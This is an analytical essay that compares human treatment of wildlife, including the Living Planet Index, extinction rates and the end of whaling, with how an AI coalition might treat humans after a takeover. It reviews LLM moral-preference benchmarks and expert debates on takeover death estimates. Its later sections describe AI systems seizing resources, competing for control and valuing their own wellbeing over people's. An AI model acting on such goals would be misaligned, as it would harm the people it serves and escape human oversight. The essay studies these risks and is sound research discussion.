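Pet and stray dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. The estimate for wild land mammals is quite uncertain because nobody has counted most bats and rodents, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

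Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in a later study that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. Since then, the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half, while that of people and their domestic mammals has grown to about five times what it was.

Total weight is a poor measure of how well animals live, since cattle can weigh a great deal in total and still live badly. It is better evidence of how people divide land. Farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land, and most of that is used for grazing or growing animal feed. The desire for meat and milk has therefore affected how much land is left for wild mammals much more than the desire to preserve those mammals has.

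### What the Living Planet Index measures

The most widely quoted figure on wildlife is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation group WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London. In the 2024 edition, the index fell 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. People often misunderstand this number. UNEP, for example, writes that 73 percent of wildlife populations have vanished.

The index is an average of rates of change. Its compilers collect repeated counts of particular vertebrate populations, such as the salmon in one river. The 2024 edition used almost 35,000 populations of 5,495 species. For each population, they calculate how much the number *N* changed from one year to the next:

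*d* = log₁₀(*N* this year ÷ *N* last year)

They average *d* across the populations of each species, then across species, giving more weight to groups and regions that contain more species. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and each year they multiply it by 10 to the power of that year's average *d*.

The index is a geometric mean, so a tiny population has as much influence on it as a huge one. Suppose the world has only two species, each with a single population. The deer double from 10,000 to 20,000, a factor of 2, and the frogs collapse from 100 to 1, a factor of 0.01. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.01, or about 0.14, so the index falls by 86 percent even though the number of animals has almost doubled and neither population has vanished. This weighting is reasonable, because someone who cares about species should worry more about the frogs. But a 73 percent fall in the index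 doesn't mean that the number of animals fell by 73 percent.

A few steep declines can also pull the average down a long way. In *Clustered Versus Catastrophic Global Vertebrate Declines*, Leung and colleagues (2020) found that fewer than 3 percent of populations accounted for the fall in an earlier version of the index. Without them, the average trend was slightly upward. Defenders of the index reply that conservationists most need to know about populations in steep decline. That is a good reason to report those losses, but it doesn't make them typical. Leung and colleagues also found strong declines across whole groups of species in the Indo-Pacific, so the losses are not confined to a few populations.

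Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Mathematical Biases in the Calculation of the Living Planet Index Lead to Overestimation of Vertebrate Population Decline*. They note that other studies of the same counts find increases and decreases roughly in balance, and trace much of the difference to the calculation. One problem is that zero has no logarithm, so the compilers have to replace a count of zero with a small number, and the size of the resulting drop depends on the number they pick. Toszogyova and colleagues don't conclude that wildlife is fine. The populations that scientists monitor are not a random sample, so neither a fall of 73 percent nor a rough balance can safely be extended to all vertebrates.

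The index fell by 95 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but by 35 percent in Europe and Central Asia and 39 percent in North America. These differences are easy to misread, because rich countries can afford more conservation but had also cleared much of their forest and killed many of their large animals long before 1970, when the index starts.

### How many species have died out

The Red List, the main worldwide register of species' extinction risk, records a little over 900 extinctions since 1500, about half a percent of the species assessed. More than a quarter of the assessed species are at risk of extinction.

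The true number of extinctions is certainly higher, because nobody has assessed most insects, snails and fungi. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction: Fact, Fiction or Speculation?*, extrapolated from a sample of land snails to estimate that 150,000 to 260,000 of the 2 million known species may have gone extinct since 1500. Snails that live on a single island are unusually easy to wipe out, so the estimate may be too high for other animals. Estimates of the current extinction rate also vary widely. The OECD puts it at 35 times the natural rate, based on a study that counted losses of whole vertebrate genera (groups of related species), while The Nature Conservancy puts it at 1,000 times.

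Recorded extinctions may have slowed. Saban and Wiens (2025) analysed 912 of them in *Unpacking the Extinction Crisis* and found that the rate for several major groups peaked about a century ago. Many of the species lost earlier lived on islands and died out after ships brought rats, cats and goats. A slower rate now doesn't mean that the remaining species are safe, because the most vulnerable island species may already be gone and habitat loss on continents could take much longer to drive a species extinct.

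Conservation probably explains some of the slowdown. Bolam and colleagues (2021) tried to measure its effect in *How Many Bird and Mammal Extinctions Has Recent Conservation Action Prevented?* They gave experts information about each candidate species' numbers, the threats to it and the work done to conserve it. The experts estimated how likely the species would have been to die out without that work, first separately and then again after seeing one another's answers. Bolam and colleagues concluded that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. Fifteen species died out, or probably did, in the same period, so without conservation there would have been about three or four times as many extinctions.

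The experts may have been generous, since many work in conservation, but some cases are hard to dispute. By the late 1960s Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from the Central Asian steppe, survived only in captivity, and every one alive today descends from animals that people bred and, in some cases, later released.

Rescuing a species often costs less than protecting land that farmers want. A few dozen people with a breeding centre can keep a bird species alive, much as a land trust can preserve a forest, without anyone else having to change what they eat.

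*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether conservation works more generally by pooling 186 studies covering 665 trials. Each trial compared places or populations that received help to similar ones that did not. In two-thirds of the trials, wildlife improved or declined more slowly with help. In about a fifth, it did worse than without it. The success rate may be somewhat too high, because scientists are more likely to monitor well-run projects and to publish good results. Even so, the overall decline of wildlife is hard to blame on incompetent conservationists. They usually help where they work, but they work in relatively few places, and the pressures elsewhere are much greater.

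### How commercial whaling ended

For decades, people's slight concern for whales failed to stop a profitable whaling industry, but eventually it succeeded. Whalers killed almost 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including about 700,000 in the 1960s, according to *Emptying the Oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014).

For most of that time, the whaling countries were supposedly limiting their catch. In 1946 they signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission, whose stated purpose was to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. The commission set one quota for the whole Antarctic, usually around 15,000 "blue whale units" a year. A unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

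The whaling quota covered all species together, so fleets could go on killing blue whales after they had become rare, as long as they found enough fin whales to make the voyage profitable. No fleet had its own share of the quota, so each raced to kill as many whales as it could before the others used it up, and a captain who spared a whale left it for a competitor. Scientists warned that the quota was too high, but any government could exempt itself from a lower one by filing an objection, so the commission rarely approved a limit that the whaling countries disliked.

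Cheating made this worse. Using Soviet whaling fleets' own records, Ivashchenko and Clapham found in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that the fleets killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and failed to report about 179,000 of them. The number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 before industrial whaling to perhaps 360 in the early 1970s.

The commission became stricter only after much of the damage was done. It banned killing humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963 and blue whales soon afterwards, and replaced the blue whale unit with separate quotas for each species in 1972. That year a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the commission refused. By the early 1980s its quotas had fallen to around 14,000 whales a year. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial quotas to zero from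 the 1985–86 season, a ban that remains in force.

Some whales have recovered well. Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimated that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had fallen from about 27,000 to 450 by the mid-1950s, and had since returned to about 25,000. Antarctic blue whales are increasing too, but are probably still at only a few percent of their former number.

Economists and conservationists disagree about what ended large-scale whaling. *What Saved the Whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2004) argues that the industry was already collapsing for economic reasons. Manufacturers had replaced whale oil with vegetable oils in margarine and soap, and the remaining whales were harder to find. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963, the Netherlands in 1964 and Norway in 1968, long before the ban.

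But profit alone would not necessarily have saved the whales. In *The Economics of Overexploitation*, Colin Clark (1973) explained why even a single owner with no competitors might choose to wipe out a slow-breeding animal. Suppose a whale stock is worth $100 million and grows by 5 percent a year. Harvesting only the growth earns $5 million a year forever. Killing every whale and investing the money at 10 percent earns $10 million a year. The hunt may stop before the last whale dies, because whales cost more to find as they become scarce, but that depends on the price of whale products and not on anyone's concern for whales.

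The case that concern for whales made a difference rests mostly on the last stage. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released a record of humpback songs that sold more than 100,000 copies, and by the mid-1970s Greenpeace activists were steering small boats between whales and harpoons. Many countries that didn't hunt whales joined the commission in the years before 1982, which gave opponents of whaling the three-quarters majority they needed for a ban. Those countries gave up almost nothing by voting for it. Countries with something to lose could still object, and Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union did. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to Alaskan fishing grounds, so in that case a government that cared about whales, or whose voters did, had to pressure one that wanted to continue whaling.

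The timing suggests that both sides are partly right. The yearly whale catch fell from about 70,000 in the 1960s to around 14,000 before the 1982 vote, and is under 1,000 in a typical recent year. About four-fifths of the fall came before the ban, mostly because whales had become scarce and demand had dropped. But the countries that voted against the ban still thought the remaining hunt was worth defending, and concern for whales probably ended most of it.

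The ban has not had to withstand a strong revival in demand. Norway hunts minke whales under its old objection to the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. But few people in either country eat whale regularly, and the Japanese hunt has relied on government subsidies.

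## Tests of AI models: concern for weaker beings, alone and in groups

How humans treat whales and hens is only indirect evidence about AI systems. Researchers can also present current systems with moral choices. These are mainly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. A model has no income, so researchers can't measure its concern by what it would pay. The 500 outcomes ranged from getting a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and looked for scores that would predict the answers. If a model nearly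 always picks one outcome over another, that outcome gets a much higher score, and if it picks each about half the time, the two scores are about the same.

The scores predicted choices more accurately for larger models. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

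score = *a* × ln(number of lives) + *b*

By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

The ratio of ten to one may partly reflect how little the scores respond to the number of lives, so it is not necessarily evidence of a strong prejudice. Suppose one Japanese life scores 1 point higher than one American life. If *a* is 1 for both countries, about 2.7 American lives score the same as one Japanese life. If *a* is 0.25, it takes about 55. A slight preference can therefore produce a very unequal exchange rate when a model hardly responds to numbers, like the survey respondents who offered about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

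Another doubt is that models' moral judgements may be highly sensitive to how a question is framed, as Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) warn in *Speciesism in AI*. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) looks for conflicts between a model's moral answers. In one example, a model's answer supports a decision because it gives people equal access to the internet and educational resources, but another of its answers is that giving library funds to the busiest branches could be morally justifiable. This example is fairly mild, since a person might give both answers too.

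Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affected their results by repeating their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The scores of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. But every variation was a forced choice between two states of the world. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest picked their top-scoring option only a little over 60 percent of the time.

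Larger models also had more similar scores. If that continued in much stronger systems, either all members of a coalition would tend to care about people or none would, so a lone caring member would be less likely.

### What models say about animals

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested 17 models for speciesism, or treating beings worse because of their species. They used 1,003 short statements, such as a remark about how durable a pair of buffalo-hide boots is. On average, the models identified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but rated only 34 percent as morally wrong. The models rated 49 percent of the statements about fur as wrong and 28 percent of those about meat, much as Western opinion would suggest. Newer models were not reliably stricter. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rated 30, 19 and 21 percent of the statements as wrong.

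Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, some of the dilemmas that psychologists had given people. In a dilemma about two sinking boats, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs, even more consistently than adults do. But when a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities needed the same medicine, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, five of the seven favoured it, whereas human participants favoured the human every time.

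Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. If AI systems became far more capable than people, this would be bad for people, because a decision-maker that ranked beings by mental capacity would rank them below those systems. However, the questions drew attention to mental capacity, and the original studies were probably in the models' training data.

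The AnimalHarmBench benchmark originally measured whether a model's answers made harm to animals more likely. Its developers replaced the scoring partly because it penalised help with illegal animal rescues but treated legal factory farming as neutral. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* instead scores a model's reasoning on 13 criteria, such as whether it considers animals' interests and prioritises severe harms. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, Grok 4 Fast 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65.

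Some of the marking is debatable. Claude Haiku said it would save a wild boar over a farmed pig, because farmers can breed more pigs and the boar matters to its ecosystem. The AI judge marked this answer wrong for showing prejudice in favour of wild animals, but many conservationists would give the same answer.

Models' scores on this benchmark are also easy to change. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.555, the lowest overall. After the group Compassion in Machine Learning trained it further on about 3,000 artificial examples, it scored 0.723, the highest. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* prompted one model, Qwen3-32B, to play characters ranging from a follower of Descartes to an opponent of speciesism, and found that the benchmark ranked the resulting risks to animals correctly. The benchmark can therefore detect differences in what a model says, but the same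 model can be made to say very different things. Sentient Futures also reports that models can score nearly 100 percent if they see the marking criteria first.

### When a user pushes back

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, tested whether models keep to their stated concern under pressure. Each of about 1,088 conversations began with an ordinary question, such as whether an expensive bark collar that sprays citrus is worth the money. The user then asked about animal welfare directly and pushed back three times, for example by saying that stricter standards would ruin farmers. Another AI model scored how readily the model raised animal welfare unprompted, and then how well it kept to its position:

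| Model | Raised welfare unprompted | After first pushback | After third pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Every model made concessions, and they conceded most to appeals to what other people do and to economic arguments. They defended pets best, then wild animals, farmed animals and invertebrates, which is much the same order people would follow.

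The exact scores are not very reliable. Three human experts who rated some of the conversations agreed poorly with one another, and their scores averaged 0.27 lower than the AI judge's. An earlier Claude model wrote the opening questions, which may have helped Claude Opus notice the animals in them. A model may also give in to an argument because it was trained to be agreeable, so giving in may not show how it would act if nobody argued with it.

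### Booking the bullfight

*TAC* (Travel Agent Compassion) tests how models act while carrying out a task. In the test, described in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, ten models could search a catalogue and book activities. An enthusiastic user asked for something to do in a place such as Seville, without mentioning animals. The option that best matched the request always involved harm to animals, such as a bullfight or an elephant ride, but the catalogue also listed less harmful options.

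Picking at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine models avoided them between 18 and 47 percent of the time. Yet these models can explain what is wrong with bullfighting when asked.

This looks like the vote-buy gap but may have a different explanation. A shopper who buys caged eggs saves her own money, while a model that books a bullfight gains nothing and gives the user what he seems to want. The developers accept that part of the result may come from obedience to the request rather than indifference to animals.

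In a second version, the models worked for a travel company whose stated values included care for "the people, animals, and places" affected by a trip. The company didn't say which activities to avoid. The share of less harmful bookings rose for all ten models, by 48 percentage points on average. Most of the models evidently could take animals into account, but often didn't until their employer mentioned them. This resembles Greenblatt's worry that organisations neglect their smallest priorities, though here one sentence in the instructions was often enough to overcome the neglect. The test has only 13 scenarios, all about travel, and its developers decided which options were harmful.

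### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgements models made alone with those they made after discussion. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ and two Qwen models. Each model first rated how acceptable an action in a moral dilemma was, from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, and each then gave a final rating in private.

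Discussion made the models more willing to harm one person directly to help others, for example by pushing someone to their death to save five people. Across all six models, it multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. A model with a 30 percent chance of giving a rating of 5 or more when alone would have about a 44 percent chance after discussion. Gemma 3 changed the most, and GPT-4.1 changed clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not clearly change when the harm was indirect, as when flipping a switch would kill one person but save several.

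In one discussion, two copies of a model considered a dilemma in which a doctor will take both of a parent's children for lethal experiments unless the parent hands over one of them. At first, one copy rated handing over a child a 2 and the other rated it a 3. They praised and repeated each other's points until both gave it a 6, and one then gave it a 7 in private.

Human groups also tend to be more willing than individuals to accept harm for a greater benefit. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study by Rokosz and colleagues which found that this happens because groups pay more attention to consequences. The explanation seems to vary between models. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it did more good, but Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with worse overall results. Calling all of this "more utilitarian" is therefore misleading. On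 a separate questionnaire, willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others clearly rose in five of the six models. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial between people, but their estimates show impartiality falling in five of the six models.

A coalition of AI systems that cared very little about people might still spare them because of a rule against killing. In these experiments, discussion made several models more willing to break such rules, but they were weighing some people's lives against other people's, whereas a coalition would weigh people's lives against its own projects.

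We also can't learn from these groups what happens to a lone member that cares, because every member was a copy of the same model. Keshmirian and colleagues leave groups with different starting views to later research. They cite Weng and colleagues, who found that models tend to conform to their peers' answers. If this also applies to moral views, a lone caring member might give up its concern during the discussion, before the group votes or bargains.

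### Models without power of their own

None of the models in these tests had to give up anything of its own. Choosing "A" over "B" didn't save or kill anyone, and a more humane booking at most left a fictional tourist less satisfied. The results therefore don't show how much any model would give up to help weaker beings a little more.

The models were also working for people who had trained them to be useful and could correct or replace them. When a model books a bullfight, we can't easily tell how much the choice reflects its own concern for the bull and how much it reflects training to please the customer. A coalition would have no customer to please, so a model that neglects animals today might treat people better than we would expect from its bookings. But if it favours people now mainly because its developers reward it for doing so, it might treat them worse than we would expect from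 its answers.

A more relevant experiment would give several models different goals and a limited budget to divide, and make one of them care slightly about a group with no say in the decision. Researchers could vary the decision rule and the number of models that care, as Falk and colleagues did with people and mice. Because the researchers would assign the concern and the budget themselves, the experiment could show how a weak preference fares in bargaining among models, but not whether far stronger systems would have that preference.

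## Does the human record carry over to a coalition of AI systems?

AI systems have never held nearly all power and decided what to do with people, so forecasters have to judge how much they can learn from how humans treat animals. Christiano thinks this record gives grounds for moderate hope. Soares and Yudkowsky think it is a poor guide to AI systems, and discouraging to the extent that it applies.

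### The only powerful minds anyone has observed

Christiano thinks people care a little about cows getting what the cows want. He thinks people kill cows because doing so meaningfully helps them get something else, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He takes Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this kind of concern. He estimates that humans devote more than a millionth, and asks what could make humans so unusual.

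Perhaps people who expect AI systems to be kind are just assuming that other minds share human quirks. Humans like ice cream, but that is no reason to think AI systems will. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind. People ask because their lives depend on the answer, and they would ask even if they weren't kind themselves.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors lived among allies, had to trade favours, and understood other people by imagining themselves in the same position. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky might give evolved aliens a 5 percent chance of being kind and AI systems almost none. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list of accidents. If ten separate influences each made humans a little kinder, he argues, other minds will probably have influences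 of their own, and some of those will push towards kindness. AI systems already have a few, since they learn by imitating people and their developers reward them for seeming kind.

Christiano takes one argument against his view seriously. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors weren't smart enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI systems after the systems are smart enough to notice. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness lowered a system's score in training. A very slight concern for weaker beings might rarely affect the score.

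One example can't show that kindness is common, but it does make it hard to defend near-certainty that AI systems will lack it. Christiano would start from roughly even odds that they will have it. He could imagine arguments about the peculiarities of human history lowering that to 10 percent, but not to a tenth of a percent. He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, for example because AI systems might fight one another, or care about people but fail to coordinate.

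### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt expects roughly the same number of deaths. In the Redwood Research notes he guesses that about half of all people would die if AI systems took over against their developers' intentions, and that humanity would go extinct about a quarter of the time. He considers three causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
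| AI systems want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | about 25% of people on average | 5% |

Slight concern matters mainly for the first cause. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail to save them, because the systems might be impatient, race one another without coordination, or never get around to something so minor. Together, these estimates give people about a 70 percent chance of being spared because of a small motive. He also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the systems would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people, which improves the odds slightly.

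The 85 percent includes motives that have nothing to do with kindness. The AI systems might meet aliens who would reward them for having kept people alive. Some theorists think that civilisations too far apart to communicate could also trade, if each could predict what the other would do in return. In a later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that such trade would give AI systems enough reason to spare people at about 75 percent, provided that they cared about the trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He put the chance that they would care enough about people to spare them without such trade at about 35 percent. By then he had also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, to perhaps 35 percent.

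How people treat animals is evidence mainly about the lower figure. If the systems' own concern is 35 percent likely and fails a fifth of the time, it would save people from the expansion in only 28 percent of takeovers. Outside pressure has some precedent in the human record, since Japan dropped its objection to the whaling ban after the United States threatened its fishing access. The comparison is limited, though, because Japan was responding to a known trading partner, and nobody knows whether the aliens exist.

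These percentages are opinions, and people who reason in much the same way give very different estimates. One reader of the notes followed Greenblatt's argument and put the chance of any such motive, including trade with aliens, at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

### Pandas, parasites and people

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that AI systems would care about people even slightly. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they guess that growing fond of whatever they come across is a quirk of humans, perhaps related to peer pressure and a tribal past. Keeping people flourishing is also rarely the most efficient way to achieve another goal, so an AI would do it only if it wanted flourishing people in particular.

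Soares and Yudkowsky then suppose that an AI did pick up some concern for people. If developers had given it the whole of human values at a very low weight, people might do well once its stronger wants were satisfied. They think training is more likely to instil fragments of human values. An AI with only a fragment would not acquire the rest by becoming richer, and its other wants would distort the fragment it had.

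*If Anyone Builds It* uses human conservation as an example of how other preferences can distort concern for a species. People favour pandas and would alter parasites that hurt their hosts. A person who doesn't hate jewel wasps can still want to make them lay their eggs in plants, because she dislikes suffering. An AI's other wants could similarly change its idea of what kind of human is worth preserving.

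People favour some species over others. Ten mammals and birds once received more than half of American spending on endangered species. But a strict rule can protect unappealing species, as it did the flower-loving fly in California. AI systems might likewise favour humans, because they learn far more about us than about any other animal.

But people may still alter an animal they favour. They adore pugs, and have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

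Christiano replies that most people who want to help a creature would stop if they found that it hated the help. He imagines a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave them a tiny corner of the universe, while another insists the humans will remake their society in some way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first is closer to right, because ordinary attempts to respect someone's wishes include respecting their independence.

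Soares worries that people might agree to each of a series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. He worries less about help that people would reject outright. Children are a hard case even for a well-meaning AI, which would have to decide whether a baby's wishes include growing up. Another participant suggested that a cautious AI could leave people alone, which is sensible if the AI cares more about avoiding harm than about improving people. During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that an AI would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

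Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault drew similar replies. One reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky was describing an agent with no interest in the cause, so this doesn't refute him.

Another reader thought the comparison unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already have. A third imagined a future AI answering that every other species, and every earlier generation of AI, could make the same request. The history of how people treat animals gives little support to a claim based on having been there first. Owls lived in Oregon's forests long before loggers arrived, but they got protection only when enough people wanted to protect them.

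### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, raised a different doubt. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI about as capable as a person would care about weaker beings. He expects any such concern to change beyond recognition as the AI becomes more powerful and examines its own ideas.

Every word of "respect the preferences of existing weak agents" is open to interpretation. An AI might question why existing beings should count for more than better ones it could create. It might decide that its kindness should go to some idealised human, and that no living person comes close. Habryka suspects that if he thought about it for long enough, he would stop giving special weight to whoever is alive now. He compares this to how people today regard their ancestors' sky gods. We no longer believe there is anything there to care for, though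 we don't hate those gods or deliberately neglect them.

Christiano doubts that people would give up 99 percent of their kindness towards existing beings after reflection, and thinks most people would find the suggestion odd. Greenblatt finds it implausible that humans would choose, on reflection, to wipe out other humans who wanted to live. He adds that people would probably make promises and trades before they finished reflecting, and that these could bind them later. Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would foresee where its reflection might lead and steer away from results that horrified it.

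The last reply works only against changes that the AI would find horrifying in advance. Habryka's example of the gods describes a gradual loss of interest, which each generation might welcome. The treatment of animals can't settle this, because no human group has reflected with anything like the power and time that an AI might have. Concern for whales grew as people learned more about them, which is mildly encouraging. But just six rounds of discussion made several language models more willing to break moral rules.

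### When people spend more on harm than on help

Even if an AI kept a little kindness toward people, its other goals might harm them more than the kindness helped them. One critic of Christiano accepted that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animals, but pointed out that they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Worldwide spending supports this criticism, with over $30 going to activities that damage nature for every dollar spent protecting it.

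The criticism refutes any forecast based only on the size of the kindness budget. But people harm animals for particular reasons. They want an animal's meat or the land it lives on. An AI would do comparable harm to people only if it strongly wanted something that it could best get by harming them. Christiano's claim that people kill cows only for a meaningful gain is useful because it draws attention to the size of the gain.

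For people, that gain can be small. Ending cages for the European Union's hens would add less than a euro to a person's yearly spending on eggs, and governments still haven't done it. Nearly half of the students who decided alone in Bonn let a mouse die for 10 euros. It is a stretch to call these gains "meaningful", but as a share of what people have, they are still far larger than what Greenblatt estimates an AI would gain by killing everyone.

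### How little sparing people would cost

A billionth of a $60,000 income is six thousandths of a cent. Voters and shoppers never face a choice about a sum that small, so when they refuse to pay an extra dollar for eggs, that doesn't show they would refuse at Greenblatt's price. By this comparison, judging AI systems by the human record would make us too pessimistic about them.

But people often fail to provide help that would cost almost nothing. In 2020 the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in public money. A billionth of the American economy that year was about $21,000. Governments that created reserves between 2004 and 2014 could have covered about thirty times as many unprotected vertebrate species for the same money by choosing different sites. The snail received so little because helping it was nobody's priority, not because people had a stronger desire to spend that $21,000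 on something else.

This is the best evidence in the record for Greenblatt's worry about tiny priorities, but it probably carries over only in part. Few officials have heard of the snail, and their working hours are limited. A coalition of AI systems could hardly overlook the eight billion people who had built its members, and finding out what those people need would take it very little effort.

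Protecting people would require the largest sacrifice at the beginning. Greenblatt's delay of less than a month covers only moving people into shelters. In the discussion of his notes, he estimated that leaving the Earth in good condition would probably mean a delay of less than a year, and at most about three. After a few decades, a patient AI could give people an entire star and lose almost nothing by comparison.

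One reader replied that even a short delay loses a lot in absolute terms, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. That would matter to an AI that counted galaxies, but very little to one that judged the loss as a share of what it had. The amounts people offer to pay for wildlife suggest that humans judge losses partly by absolute size and partly by share.

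### Whether people are in the way

Wild animals tend to do badly where people want their land and better where they don't. At first, the Earth would be the most valuable place an AI coalition had, because it would contain nearly all of the factories, mines and power stations. Once industry had spread through the solar system, the coalition would have much less need for the Earth, which blocks almost none of the Sun's light.

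Keeping people alive could take even less light than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. He uses this figure to argue that people's survival would depend on whether an AI wanted them alive, not on the size of the solar system, since even a far smaller system would supply enough energy.

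Early on, heat and pollution from the coalition's industry might kill people. Later, solar collectors around the Sun could leave the Earth in the dark. The coalition could keep the Earth lit by leaving a small gap in the collectors, but to avoid the early harm it would have to slow down when speed was most valuable to it.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that an AI with goals of its own would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because conflicts between species and between human groups have often ended without catastrophe. That is true of the past conflicts, but often for reasons that would not help people in a conflict with AI. Many undisturbed animals live on steep or remote land that farmers don't want, and the total weight of wild mammals has more than halved since 1850. An AI that ignored people could also harm them, as a farmer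 who drains a marsh harms the frogs without thinking about them.

### One member's veto or one member's act

As in the Bonn mouse groups, one member acting alone could cause all the deaths, since a single AI system whose heavy industry boiled the Earth's oceans would kill everyone. A system that cares about people therefore needs a joint plan that restrains the other members of the coalition.

A coalition is assumed to have a shared plan, but the plan would protect people only if members couldn't ignore it. If members could exempt themselves, as governments could from the International Whaling Commission's limits, the coalition would protect people about as poorly as the commission protected blue whales. If every member had to consent before the group could endanger the Earth, one member that cared slightly about people might be enough to prevent it.

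The systems might not form a coalition in time. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind the leading AI developer, because the real industry looked about that close at the start of 2026. That starting point is plausible, though a scenario isn't evidence that events will go this way. If the companies' systems then competed for resources and built successors, the successors best at seizing resources would multiply. Concern for people would give a system no advantage and might put it at a small disadvantage, which could matter after many generations even if it were very slight.

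A patient system could compete as hard as its rivals now and act on its values later, once it had a secure agreement with them. This would work well for a system that wanted to fill distant galaxies with art, but badly for one that wanted to keep people alive, unless the people survived the competition or the system stored enough information to recreate them.

A coalition of AI systems would also contain far fewer potential rescuers than humanity does. Among eight billion people, somebody will be willing to devote a career to almost any bird or mammal species. People would be less likely to find such a supporter among ten AI systems, particularly if the systems' preferences are as similar as those of today's largest language models. But each system would be far more powerful than a bird enthusiast, so one supporter might be enough to protect people.

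### Whether altered or confined people would be enough

Those who care about a weaker being usually decide for themselves what counts as helping it. Californian voters who wanted better lives for hens got a law that allowed roomier cages. Conservationists accepted captivity for Przewalski's horse because the alternative was extinction.

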